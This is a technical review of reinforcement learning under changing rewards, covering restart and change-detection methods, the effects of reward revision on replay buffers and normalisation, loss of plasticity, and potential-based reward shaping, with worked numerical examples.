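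The bound covers the worst case, but real changes are often gentler. In *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023), a policy designed for rewards that drift smoothly consistently did better than Rexp3 on both synthetic and real data.

### Restarts that keep some knowledge

Restarting sets the agent back further in a task with states, because the agent has more to relearn. RestartQ-UCB, a version of Q-learning by Mao and colleagues, raises every value estimate to the highest possible return at each restart. Each action's estimate then stays high until the agent has tried the action enough to correct it. The method's regret bound also grows with T^(2/3) and the cube root of the variation.

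Nonaka and colleagues point out that RestartQ-UCB is wasteful because it discards everything the agent has learned and restarts on schedule even if the current policy still works. They propose three remedies.

A partial restart raises each estimate only as far as the variation budget requires. If the learned value of an action is 0.3, the transitions are fixed, and the reward budget is 0.2, the agent can restart from 0.5. In an episode of five steps with rewards of at most 1, a full restart would raise the estimate for the first step to 5. But the agent has to know the budget to do a partial restart.

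With adaptive restarts, the agent restarts only when it expects to earn more by restarting than by continuing. It measures its total reward over a window of episodes and compares it with the totals it earned while learning and at its best. Suppose these are 50 now, 20 while learning and 100 at best, and there is time for ten more windows. Continuing should earn 500, while restarting should earn 20 + 9 × 100 = 920, so the agent restarts. With only one and a half windows left, it would continue, because continuing should earn 75 and restarting 70. This test misses changes that don't reduce the agent's reward, such as a better option appearing elsewhere.

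Selective restarts adjust only the estimates along the route to a state whose estimated value has changed.

The researchers tested these ideas on randomly generated tasks and on a combination-lock task with sparse rewards, running each trial five times. Combining partial and adaptive restarts reduced dynamic regret by 74% on the random tasks and by 45% on the lock task with abrupt changes. Selective restarts reduced it by 91% on the same lock task. But the selective version used a different learner, which the researchers did not test without restarts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the restarts. The selective version's performance also began to decline after thousands of episodes.

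### Detecting changes without knowing how many to expect

An agent can also restart only when it has evidence of a change. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random. It records the resulting rewards and transitions separately and does not learn from them. A statistical test then checks whether any of their averages has shifted by more than chance would explain. If so, the agent discards the records and everything it has learned.

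The random episodes are necessary because a good learner avoids actions that look inferior, and so would not notice if one of them improved.

This method suits tasks that change abruptly and then stay fixed for a while. If there are N changes in T episodes, its regret grows with √(NT), which matches the lower bound that Gerogiannis and colleagues prove for such tasks. With a million episodes and 8 changes, √(NT) is about 2,800, ignoring other factors. This rate is consistent with the T^(2/3) result for bandits, because the worst case there spreads the variation over many small changes. In the example with 400 batches, √(NT) is again 20,000.

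The agent doesn't need to know N for the guarantee to hold, but the changes must be far enough apart to detect, and random actions must reach every state with some minimum probability. That probability can be tiny. In the version of the corridor where every step left returns the agent to the start, random actions reach state 20 in a 20-step episode about once in a million attempts, so detecting a change in the goal reward would take millions of random episodes.

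Gerogiannis and colleagues ran DARLING for 50,000 episodes on ten kinds of task, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING received more reward than every competing method in all the tests with abrupt changes, even though almost all of the tasks violated the conditions of the proof.

The underlying learner, and not only the detector, may account for part of the advantage. In the hardest tests, the task changed every 76 episodes on average. For a task with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the paper's formula initially schedules only about one random episode in 520 to check for changes. At that rate, most changes would begin and end between checks.

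In 2021, Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo had proposed MASTER, a method with a similar aim. It treats the learning algorithm as a black box and runs several copies on a random schedule. It restarts when the rewards fall short of what the algorithm guarantees for an unchanging task. Their analysis also gave a regret bound that grows with √(NT), without requiring the agent to know N.

Gerogiannis and colleagues, who had questioned in an earlier paper whether MASTER is practical, calculate that its test needs at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes before it can detect anything. That would take about 460 million years at a thousand episodes per second. The test is so cautious that rewards could fall a long way without triggering it, so the agent would never restart in any realistic run.

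They also report an error in the proof. The analysis calculates a probability for the random schedule as if a certain condition didn't affect it, though it does, and they know of no way to repair this. Both criticisms come from the designers of a competing method. Still, the objection about the number of episodes doesn't depend on the error, because even a correct guarantee would be of little use if it only took effect after 10¹⁹ episodes.

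### Gradual forgetting and extra exploration

Agents can also adapt without restarting. Störck and colleagues pick states at random and move their estimated action values a little way towards a baseline b:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb

If η is 0.1 and b is 0, an estimate falls to 12% of its old value after 20 such updates. The arithmetic is the same as in the forgetting example, but here the estimate shrinks even if the agent doesn't visit the state. If the agent returns there, ordinary learning corrects the estimate.

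Their analysis shows that the agent should forget its old estimate completely if the baseline is likely to be closer to the truth, and otherwise keep the estimate. Since the agent usually can't tell which is closer, gradual decay is a compromise.

Störck and colleagues tested value decay on six changing tasks, three of which had changing rewards. In one, the agent had to pick up the correct one of two boxes, and the boxes swapped roles three times with no visible sign. Picking the right box earned a reward between 1 and 10, depending on speed, and picking the wrong one brought a penalty of the same size. Value decay raised the average return from 0.7 to 1.6, which is still low.

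PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, learns only from recent experience, which avoids stale replay data. It averaged 0.1 on this task but came first on three of the six tasks. Value decay had the best average rank, though the difference was not statistically significant. It also improved learning on most of the tasks when nothing changed, so not all of its benefit comes from tracking change.

A different approach is to explore more when the task is changing. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, adjust the weight λ on the entropy bonus, which keeps the policy partly random. They express the cost of each round of learning as

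C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ

where ξ measures how far the best policy has moved since the previous round, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If λ is too small, the agent is slow to follow the change, and if it is too large, the agent wastes reward on random actions. The best choice is λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so if the best policy moves four times as far, the weight should double.

The agent can't observe ξ directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from errors in the agent's value predictions. They report smaller losses and faster recovery than with standard entropy settings, across 12 tasks and four patterns of change. However, their proof covers a version that averages all the estimates since training began, and this average responds as slowly as the plain average of rewards. After 999 rounds without change, a sudden change would raise λ to only about 3% of the ideal level for that round.

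## How a changing reward disturbs deep reinforcement learning

An agent with a table of values can adapt to a new reward by giving recent evidence more weight. In deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, the replay buffer still holds rewards computed with the old reward function, and the critic's weights encode values learned from them. Both keep affecting training long after the designer changes the function.

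### What happens to one stored transition

Suppose the corridor agent earns an extra +1 for every step to the right, including the last, and its buffer contains a step from state 3 to state 4 with a reward of 1. The critic has learned that state 4 is worth 11 and state 3 is worth 10.9. The designer then removes the bonus, so the correct values are now 10 for state 4 and 9 for state 3.

When the agent replays the stored step, the target for state 3 is the stored reward plus 0.9 times the critic's current estimate for state 4. The reward, the estimate or both can be out of date.

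| Reward used | Estimate for state 4 | Target for state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (old) | 11 (old) | 10.9 |
| 0 (recomputed) | 11 (old) | 9.9 |
| 1 (old) | 10 (corrected) | 10.0 |
| 0 (recomputed) | 10 (corrected) | 9.0 |

In the first row the target equals the old estimate, so the error is zero and replaying the step leaves the estimate unchanged. If the program recomputes the rewards, replaying steps gradually corrects the old estimates, starting next to the goal and working back. An old reward, however, stays wrong until the program recomputes or deletes it.

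The error also spreads to earlier states. An estimate for state 3 that is too high by 1 raises the target for state 2 by 0.9, which raises the target for state 1 by 0.81. These errors add to those caused by the old rewards stored with those steps. A neural network can also spread the error to similar states that appear in none of the old transitions.

If half the stored steps date from before the change, the critic learns values for a bonus of +0.5 per step, which the designer never specified. This can preserve a bad policy. For example, pacing the corridor forever is the best policy when every step earns a bonus above about 1.11. After the designer removes a bonus of +2, the average bonus in the buffer stays above 1.11 until old steps make up less than about 56% of it. In a buffer of a million steps that replaces the oldest first, this takes about 444,000 new steps, assuming that every kind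 of step has the same share of old rewards.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO keep no replay buffer, so they have no old stored rewards. But as Bahrpeyma points out, they still have a critic trained on the old reward function, and their estimates of which actions did better than expected change whenever the reward does.

### Discarding old rewards or recomputing them

The simplest remedy is to empty the replay buffer each time the reward function changes, but the agent then loses all its stored experience. A robot that takes ten steps a second would need about 28 hours to collect another million transitions.

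The alternative is to keep the experience and recompute the rewards. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) did this in *PEBBLE* with simulated robots that learned from a reward model instead of a hand-written reward. A judge repeatedly compared two short clips of the robot's behaviour, and a program revised the reward model to fit the judge's choices. After every revision, the program recomputed all the rewards in the buffer. On a walking task with a four-legged robot, recomputing the rewards clearly improved average performance over ten runs.

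With 1,400 comparisons, the full system performed as well on three movement tasks as the same algorithm trained directly on the task reward. An earlier method, which Lee and colleagues rebuilt with PPO, fell short of its own task-reward baseline even with 2,100 comparisons. The rebuilt version lacked other features of the new system, including a period of free exploration before the first comparisons, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing. The test with the walking robot is better evidence of that effect.

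Recomputing rewards has drawbacks too. The program has to save everything the reward depends on and run the reward model on the whole buffer after each revision. If the reward came from a person watching live, there may be nothing to recompute it from. Potential-based shaping rewards also need care, because each one is a difference between two potentials that have to be consistent with each other.

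Bahrpeyma distinguishes between keeping an accurate record of the rewards the agent received and giving the critic a stable target. Storing the original rewards keeps the record accurate, but the critic still trains on rewards computed under different rules. Recomputing the rewards applies the same rule to every transition, but the original rewards are lost and the target changes again at the next revision. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing the storage methods, and suggests revising the reward only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time.

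### Separate value estimates

A critic can have two outputs, or value heads, one for the task reward and one for the bonus. In the corridor with +1 per step to the right, the task head would learn a value of 9 for state 3 and the bonus head a value of 1.9. Their sum is the 10.9 that a single critic would learn. If the designer removes the bonus, the program can drop the bonus head and immediately have the correct value. If the designer halves the bonus, the program halves the bonus head's output.

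This works because the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values, as long as the policy stays the same. If the new reward requires a different policy, the heads don't yet contain that policy's values. Suppose the agent was pacing between states 3 and 4 to collect +2 per step. The task head has a value of 10 for stepping right in state 4, but 0 for every action in state 3, since pacing from there never led to the goal. Without the bonus head, the agent reaches the goal from state 4, but it has to relearn how to reach state 4 from the other states.

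Successor features extend the same idea. An agent that uses them predicts which features of its surroundings it will meet in future and multiplies each prediction by that feature's reward weight (Chua, Precup and Richards, 2026, *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*). When only the weights change, the agent can reuse the predictions. The designer has to know in advance which features or reward terms might change, because a network that has learned only the total can't split it afterward.

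### Slower revisions

Revising the reward less often, or in smaller steps, gives the critic time to adjust to each change. Both approaches also help when the evidence for each revision is noisy, such as a success rate measured over a few episodes.

Bohne, Petrulionyte and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization*, analyse this trade-off for problems in which an outer learning program sets conditions for an inner one while the data drift. The outer program averages its last w estimates of how to change its settings, rather than using only the latest. The variance of the noise in this average is proportional to 1/w, so a window of 25 cuts the typical error from noise to a fifth. But the estimates in that window are 12 rounds old on average, which adds error if the best settings have changed since.

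They tested the method on drifting prediction problems and on reinforcement learning in changing environments, so their results support slower reward revisions only indirectly. If the current reward is faulty, revising it slowly also makes the agent train on the fault for longer. Bahrpeyma found no general theory of how fast a shaping reward should change, and reports that researchers choose the rate by trial and error.

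### Keeping values in a workable range

A revision can also change the size of the rewards. In principle, multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can make a neural network's updates far too large. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that with ordinary gradient descent, doubling the size of the targets quadruples the updates to the network's lower layers.

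DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, handled this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which DQN clipped to 1. Clipping changes the task, since two 10-point rewards then count for more than a 1,600-point ghost. As van Hasselt and colleagues put it, the agent optimises how often it gets rewards instead of their sum.

Their alternative, PopArt, keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the critic's targets. The network learns to predict the normalised target, (target − μ)/σ. Multiplying the prediction by σ and adding μ recovers the value in its original units.

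Updating μ and σ on their own would change every recovered value. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 2, and the network's output for some state is 0.5, which stands for a value of 11. If a change in the reward moves μ to 6 and σ to 4, the same output stands for 8, although the agent has learned nothing new about that state. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network at the same moment:

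new weights = (σ_old/σ_new) × old weights

new offset = (σ_old × old offset + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new

The output becomes 1.25, and 1.25 × 4 + 6 is again 11. But PopArt preserves wrong values as well as right ones, so if 11 was correct only under the old reward, the critic still has to unlearn it.

The optimiser, the routine that turns errors into weight changes, may already do some of the rescaling. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) reports that Adam, a common optimiser, seemed to cancel much of the difference in scale between Atari games when the network had a single value head.

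### How normalisation changes the weight of a reward

Many systems instead normalise the rewards themselves. Dividing each reward term by its own running standard deviation can reverse the designer's intentions without warning.

Suppose an agent earns a task reward of 10 on one step in 100 early in training and on one step in 5 later, as it improves. It also earns a hint reward on half its steps throughout. The designer cuts the hint reward from 2 to 0.2 so that the agent comes to rely on the task reward.

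| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of task reward | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Hint reward | 2 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of hint reward | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Task reward relative to hint, as designed | 5 times | 50 times |
| Task reward relative to hint, after normalisation | 5 times | 1.25 times |

Normalisation makes the hint four times more important, although the designer meant to make it ten times less important. Cutting the hint reduces its standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the cut exactly. The hint gains importance because the normalised task reward shrinks as the agent earns it more often.

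Dividing both reward terms by the same number keeps their ratio at each step, but rewards normalised and stored at different times will be on different scales. Subtracting a running mean, like adding a constant, can make an agent hurry to end an episode or drag it out. Keeping separate PopArt statistics for each value head, as *Return-based Scaling* did in some experiments, doesn't distort the terms' relative weights if the program converts each head's output back to its original units before adding them.

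Similar problems arise in training language models with GRPO, which generates a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with groups of two answers, where total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same normalised scores as 0 and 2, so an answer that meets two criteria gets no more credit than one that meets a single criterion. Omitting the division restores the difference, but it did not improve the results in the paper's experiments.

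*Decomposer* (2026) notes that a reward that varies a lot can also outweigh the other rewards, whatever weights the designer has set. *SLIC* (2026) describes this problem in circuit design, where a program gives every invalid design the same penalty. Suppose three valid designs earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and an invalid one gets −5. After normalisation within the group, the best valid design scores only 0.25 more than the worst. Without the invalid design, the gap would be 2.45. As the model learns to avoid invalid designs, differences in quality therefore count about ten times as much, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

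*GDPO* therefore normalises each reward separately before adding them, and *SLIC* does the same for validity and performance. *Two is better than one* (2026) adopted this approach after finding that a reward for the model's confidence in its own answers influenced training about ten times as much as a reward for agreement between answers. But separate normalisation can give different scores to two answers with the same weighted total, as the table above shows and *BalCapRL* (2026) proves. *BalCapRL* presents this as an advantage because it retains more information. It is a disadvantage if the designer chose the weights to express how much of one quality is worth giving up for another.

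### Loss of plasticity and primacy bias

Even when rewards are correct and sensibly scaled, a network may have become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learns the new task but does badly on the old one.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a related term, *primacy bias*, as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. In one experiment, training an agent too much on its first interactions could ruin the rest of its training. In another, an affected agent had collected data that were good enough to learn from, but it could not make use of them. The paper's remedy was to reset some or all of the network's weights periodically while keeping the replay buffer.

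Resetting the network after the reward function changes erases its old value estimates, but the replay buffer still contains the old rewards. Unless the program recomputes those rewards, the network will relearn values for the old reward function.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed how severe the loss can be. They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, even though the tasks were no harder.

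Researchers also trained a simulated ant-like robot with PPO and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then kept getting worse. With constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The reward function stayed the same in both experiments, so an agent can lose plasticity without a change to its reward. Penalising large weights helped, as did continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units.

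The cause of plasticity loss is still in dispute. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a shift in explanations from early overfitting to measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that keep growing. *AltNet* (2025) calls the precise cause unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to offer a unified theory, but *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) still describes the causes as not clearly identified. It reports that in PPO the extent of the loss depends strongly on how random the policy is.

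### Changes in the inputs or the environment

Most of the recent experiments on plasticity change what the agent observes or how its surroundings behave, but not the reward. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. Resetting the networks every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder of the three tasks, and its relative advantage grew as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates grew out of control.

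Researchers have measured plasticity directly by adding random offsets to a network's current outputs and checking how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of updates. *AltNet* instead used the agent's performance as a proxy for plasticity, which can't distinguish a network that has lost the ability to learn from one with poor data.

Chua and colleagues got a different result when the change was gradual. When they varied the mass of simulated robots slightly every ten episodes, methods that protect existing knowledge did better than methods that reset parts of the network. Resets may therefore suit abrupt changes better than slow ones.

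### Changes in the reward itself

These findings may not apply when only the reward changes. The agent's old experience then still shows correctly what its actions do, which it would not after a change in a robot's mass. Recomputing the rewards makes that experience fully usable.

Direct evidence is scarcer. One of Chua and colleagues' tests changed the reward by swapping which of two coloured boxes earned +1 and which earned −1. But the floor's slipperiness changed at the same time, so the test can't isolate the effect of the swap. In Störck and colleagues' box task, where nothing but the reward changed, value decay helped only somewhat. Lee and colleagues showed that recomputing rewards helps, but they didn't measure whether the network had lost plasticity.

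The two problems are plausibly linked. Lyle and colleagues, cited by Bordne and Biedenkapp, found that training a network on targets far from zero causes especially severe loss of plasticity. A small constant reward can produce such targets. In a continuing task with γ = 0.99, an extra +1 per step adds 100 to every value. Removing the bonus later might not restore the network's ability to learn.

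### Measuring progress when the reward changes

Researchers usually track training by plotting the agent's return, but this curve can't show progress if the reward is changing. An agent that walks straight from state 0 to the goal has a return of 6.56. If the designer adds a bonus of +1 for each step to the right, the return jumps to 10.66 although the agent behaves the same. The curve can also fall while the agent improves, if a bonus is fading.

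The remedy is to choose a task measure before training and never revise it. A program should apply it throughout training, in separate episodes that the agent doesn't learn from. Lee and colleagues could do this because the judge in most of their tests was a program that based its choices on the task reward. The agent never received that reward, but the researchers could plot it.

A fixed measure can still fail to capture the intended behavior. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained on a standard hand-written reward got the maximum score while walking on one leg. People taught it to use both legs with 200 comparisons of its behavior.

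Researchers need controls to show that changing the reward caused an improvement. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing the method with an agent that gets no extra reward, with the best fixed extra reward available, and with the same method after freezing its revisions. If agents succeed in 40% of test episodes with no extra reward, 70% with a frozen one and 72% with a changing one, the extra reward has helped a great deal, but there is little evidence that changing it helped. Training an agent from scratch on the final version of the reward can also help show whether the earlier versions contributed anything. All the methods being compared should get the same amount of tuning, since having more settings to adjust increases the chance of finding a lucky combination.

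Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the network's starting weights and other chance events. If success rates typically vary by 10 percentage points between runs, the difference between two five-run averages is typically off by about 6 points, so the gap between 70% and 72% is too small to show that one version is better. With 100 runs per version, as in the changing-friction experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the typical error would be about 1.4 points.

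Finally, the researchers should remove the extra reward and test the agent twice. The first test, run immediately with learning switched off, shows how well the learned policy does the task. In the second, the agent continues to train on the task reward alone, which shows whether that policy lasts. Performance may drop soon after the removal only because the critic is correcting its old values, so the second test has to run long enough to give the agent time to recover.

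## Shaping with a fixed potential

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function did reward this behaviour. On each lap the agent earned rewards while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

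### The same fault in the corridor

Suppose the six-state corridor gives a bonus of 3 for every step to the right and no penalty for a step to the left. From state 3, an agent that goes straight to the goal earns 3 on the first step and 13 on the second, for a return of 3 + 0.9 × 13 = 14.7. An agent that steps back and forth between states 3 and 4 forever earns 3 on every other step, for a return of 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.79. This is higher, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

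With a bonus of 2, finishing returns 12.8 and pacing returns 10.53, so finishing is still better. Pacing becomes better when the bonus exceeds about 2.68, a threshold that depends on the goal reward and the discount factor.

Without discounting, shaping rewards can go wrong even more easily. In Klassen's example, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step toward the goal gives an extra 3. Stepping forward and back then gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this often enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

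The obvious fix is to subtract 3 for each step back. Without discounting, the bonus for a step forward and the penalty for a step back then cancel. With γ at 0.9, the penalty counts for less because it comes one step later, so each lap still gains 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. That is too little to matter in the corridor, but it could matter in a task with smaller rewards.

### The potential and the proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that removes the profit exactly. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task reward,

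F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer picks. This property is called policy invariance.

The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) that comes from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms are left:

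γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, the first of these terms is 0. If the episode never ends, the term approaches 0 as γⁿ shrinks. Either way, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This sum is the same on every path from s₀, so chance doesn't affect it. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

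To check this in the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that states 3, 4 and 5 have potentials −2, −1 and 0. The shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 for the step from 3 to 4, and 1 for the step from 4 to 5. An agent that goes from state 3 to the goal therefore collects a discounted total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.0. Stepping back from 4 to 3 gives 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, so an agent that paces between the two states forever collects (1.1 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.81) = 2.0, the same total.

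| Reward | Finishing from state 3 | Pacing between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus of 2 per step right | 12.80 | 10.53 |
| Bonus of 3 per step right | 14.70 | 15.79 |
| Potential, minus the distance | 11.00 | 2.00 |

Shaping also changes each optimal action value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount. In state 3, the value of going right rises from 9.00 to 11.00, and the value of going left rises from 7.29 to 9.29.

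Klassen adds that the shift applies to every policy, not only to optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return with shaping also falls 0.5 short without it. This matters because training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal.

The cancellation also makes the size of the potential matter less. A designer can multiply the corridor potential by 100 and going right remains the best policy, whereas raising the plain bonus from 2 to 3 was enough to change the best policy.

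### Why other bonuses are not safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward that depends only on the state, the action and the next state preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They note that a designer who makes further assumptions about the environment may be able to use another form.

The converse holds because, if a bonus is not a difference of potentials, two routes from some state to the end of the episode must collect different bonus totals. If one route collects 1 more than the other, one can build an environment where the agent has to choose between them and the task reward favours the route with the smaller bonus by 0.5, so the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

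The qualifier allows bonuses like the 2 per step right, which is not a difference of potentials but does not change the best policy in the corridor. If the goal were worth less than about 7.47 instead of 10, though, the same bonus would make the agent pace back and forth forever, so it is safe only if the designer knows roughly what the goal is worth.

Tripling every task reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. This is the same as adding a bonus of twice the task reward, which is generally not a difference of potentials. It doesn't contradict the converse, because this bonus depends on the task reward, whereas the converse concerns a single bonus that preserves the best policy for every task reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

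### Conditions that the proof relies on

The discount factor in the shaping reward must be the one the agent learns with. Suppose states 0 to 4 all have a potential of 20 and the goal has a potential of 0. With the correct formula, the shaping reward is −2 for each step that stays in the corridor and −20 for the step into the goal. From state 4, the return is 10 − 20 = −10 for finishing and −20 for pacing, so finishing is better by 10, as it is under the task reward. If the programmer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the shaping reward for steps within the corridor is 0. The return for pacing is then 0 and the return for finishing is still −10, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

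The potential also has to be bounded, or at least grow more slowly than γⁿ shrinks. It is always bounded when there are finitely many states, but it may not be in an endless corridor with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose standing still earns 0.05 per step, walking earns nothing, and γ = 0.9. Standing still is best, with a return of 0.5. If the potential at position n is 1/0.9ⁿ, each step forward earns a shaping reward of exactly 0, while standing still at position 0 earns −0.1 per step, or a discounted total of −1. Walking forever now returns 0, which is better than the −0.5 from standing still. The proof fails here because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) stays at 1 when the agent keeps walking, instead of shrinking to 0.

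Episodes end before the leftover term can shrink to 0. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires every terminal state to have a potential of 0, a rule it credits to *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017).

For example, suppose the corridor again has a worthless exit to the left of state 0. From state 1, walking to the goal returns 7.29, while walking to the exit takes two steps and returns 0. If a program that computes potentials from images misidentifies the exit as the goal and gives it a potential of 10, the walk to the exit gains an extra 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, so the agent does best to take the worthless exit. Setting the exit's potential to 0 removes the error, even if the potentials the program computes for all the other states are also wrong.

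A time limit that is part of the task also creates terminal states, so the potential has to be 0 wherever the agent is when time runs out. If the limit exists only to restart the simulator, and the agent learns as though the episode had continued, the last state should keep its ordinary potential.

Without discounting (γ = 1), a nonzero potential at the terminal state is harmless if there is only one such state, because it adds the same amount to the return of every completed episode. But γⁿ then doesn't shrink, so it can't make the potential term vanish in episodes that never end. Klassen's version of the theorem therefore assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end when γ is 1.

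The terms cancel only if a state has the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. As Bahrpeyma notes, the classical guarantee assumes a potential that does not vary with time, so potentials that change during training need a separate argument.

### Several learners at once

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) examined how much of the guarantee holds when several agents learn in the same environment. Each agent's best policy then depends on what the others do, so the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

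The proof uses the same cancelling sum. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, shaping changes an agent's return by −Φ(s₀) no matter what the agent does, so its best response stays the same. The game therefore has the same Nash equilibria with or without shaping, no matter how many agents receive it.

Shaping may still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a gamble. If it gambles, each agent picks one of two actions, and the outcome is worth 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. The game's three equilibria are taking the safe option and matching on either of the two actions. They ran each version 100 times, with 100,000 episodes per run.

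Without shaping, the agents settled on matching 72% of the time. A potential of 5 at the start, 10 after the gamble and 15 after a match raised this to 100%. Giving the potential of 15 to the mismatch instead lowered it to 0%, and the agents settled on the safe option. They never settled on mismatching, because it is not an equilibrium.

The misleading potential also made the agents converge sooner, after about 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 without shaping. Quick convergence is therefore poor evidence that a shaping reward is good.

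For comparison, the researchers tried plain bonuses, including 10 for taking the gamble and 30 for a mismatch. This made a mismatch worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match worth 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned to mismatch.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent can get the same effect without a shaping reward. He compared two Q-learning agents that go through identical experiences. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-table entry for state s. Both agents make the same changes to their tables at every step.

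In the corridor, suppose Φ is minus the distance and the step size is 0.5. The agent with shaping starts with zeros everywhere. When it steps from state 3 to state 4, its target and error are both 1.1, so the entry for going right rises from 0 to 0.55. The agent without shaping starts with −2 in state 3 and −1 in state 4. Its target for the same step is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which is also 1.1 above its old entry, so the entry rises from −2 to −1.45 and the two agents' entries still differ by 2.

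Since the difference is the same for every action in a state, the gaps between action values are the same for both agents. They therefore behave identically if their choices depend only on these gaps, as most agents' choices do. Examples are agents that always pick the highest-valued action and agents that usually do so but sometimes pick at random. An agent that picks actions with probability proportional to their values would behave differently. With two actions valued at 1 and 3, it picks the better one 75% of the time, but if both values rise by 10, it does so only 54% of the time.

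When values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values and leaving the rewards alone, which is simpler. His proof does not extend to neural networks, where updating one state's value can also change the values of others, and where it is hard to choose starting weights that reproduce a given potential. A program can still add shaping rewards when training a network, because this does not require access to the weights.

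### A safe potential can still slow learning

The equivalence explains how a bad potential can slow an agent's learning without changing the best policy. A Q-learning agent with wrong starting values eventually corrects them, but this can take a very long time.

Suppose a designer gets the direction of the corridor wrong and gives state n a potential of −n, with 0 at the goal as the rule requires. Each step to the right from states 0 to 3 then earns a shaping reward between −0.9 and −0.6, while each step to the left earns at least 1, except for bumping into the wall at state 0. The final step into the goal earns 4, which offsets all the earlier negative rewards, so going right everywhere is still the best policy. But the agent can't learn about that final reward until it has reached the goal, and until then it learns from the shaping rewards to go left.

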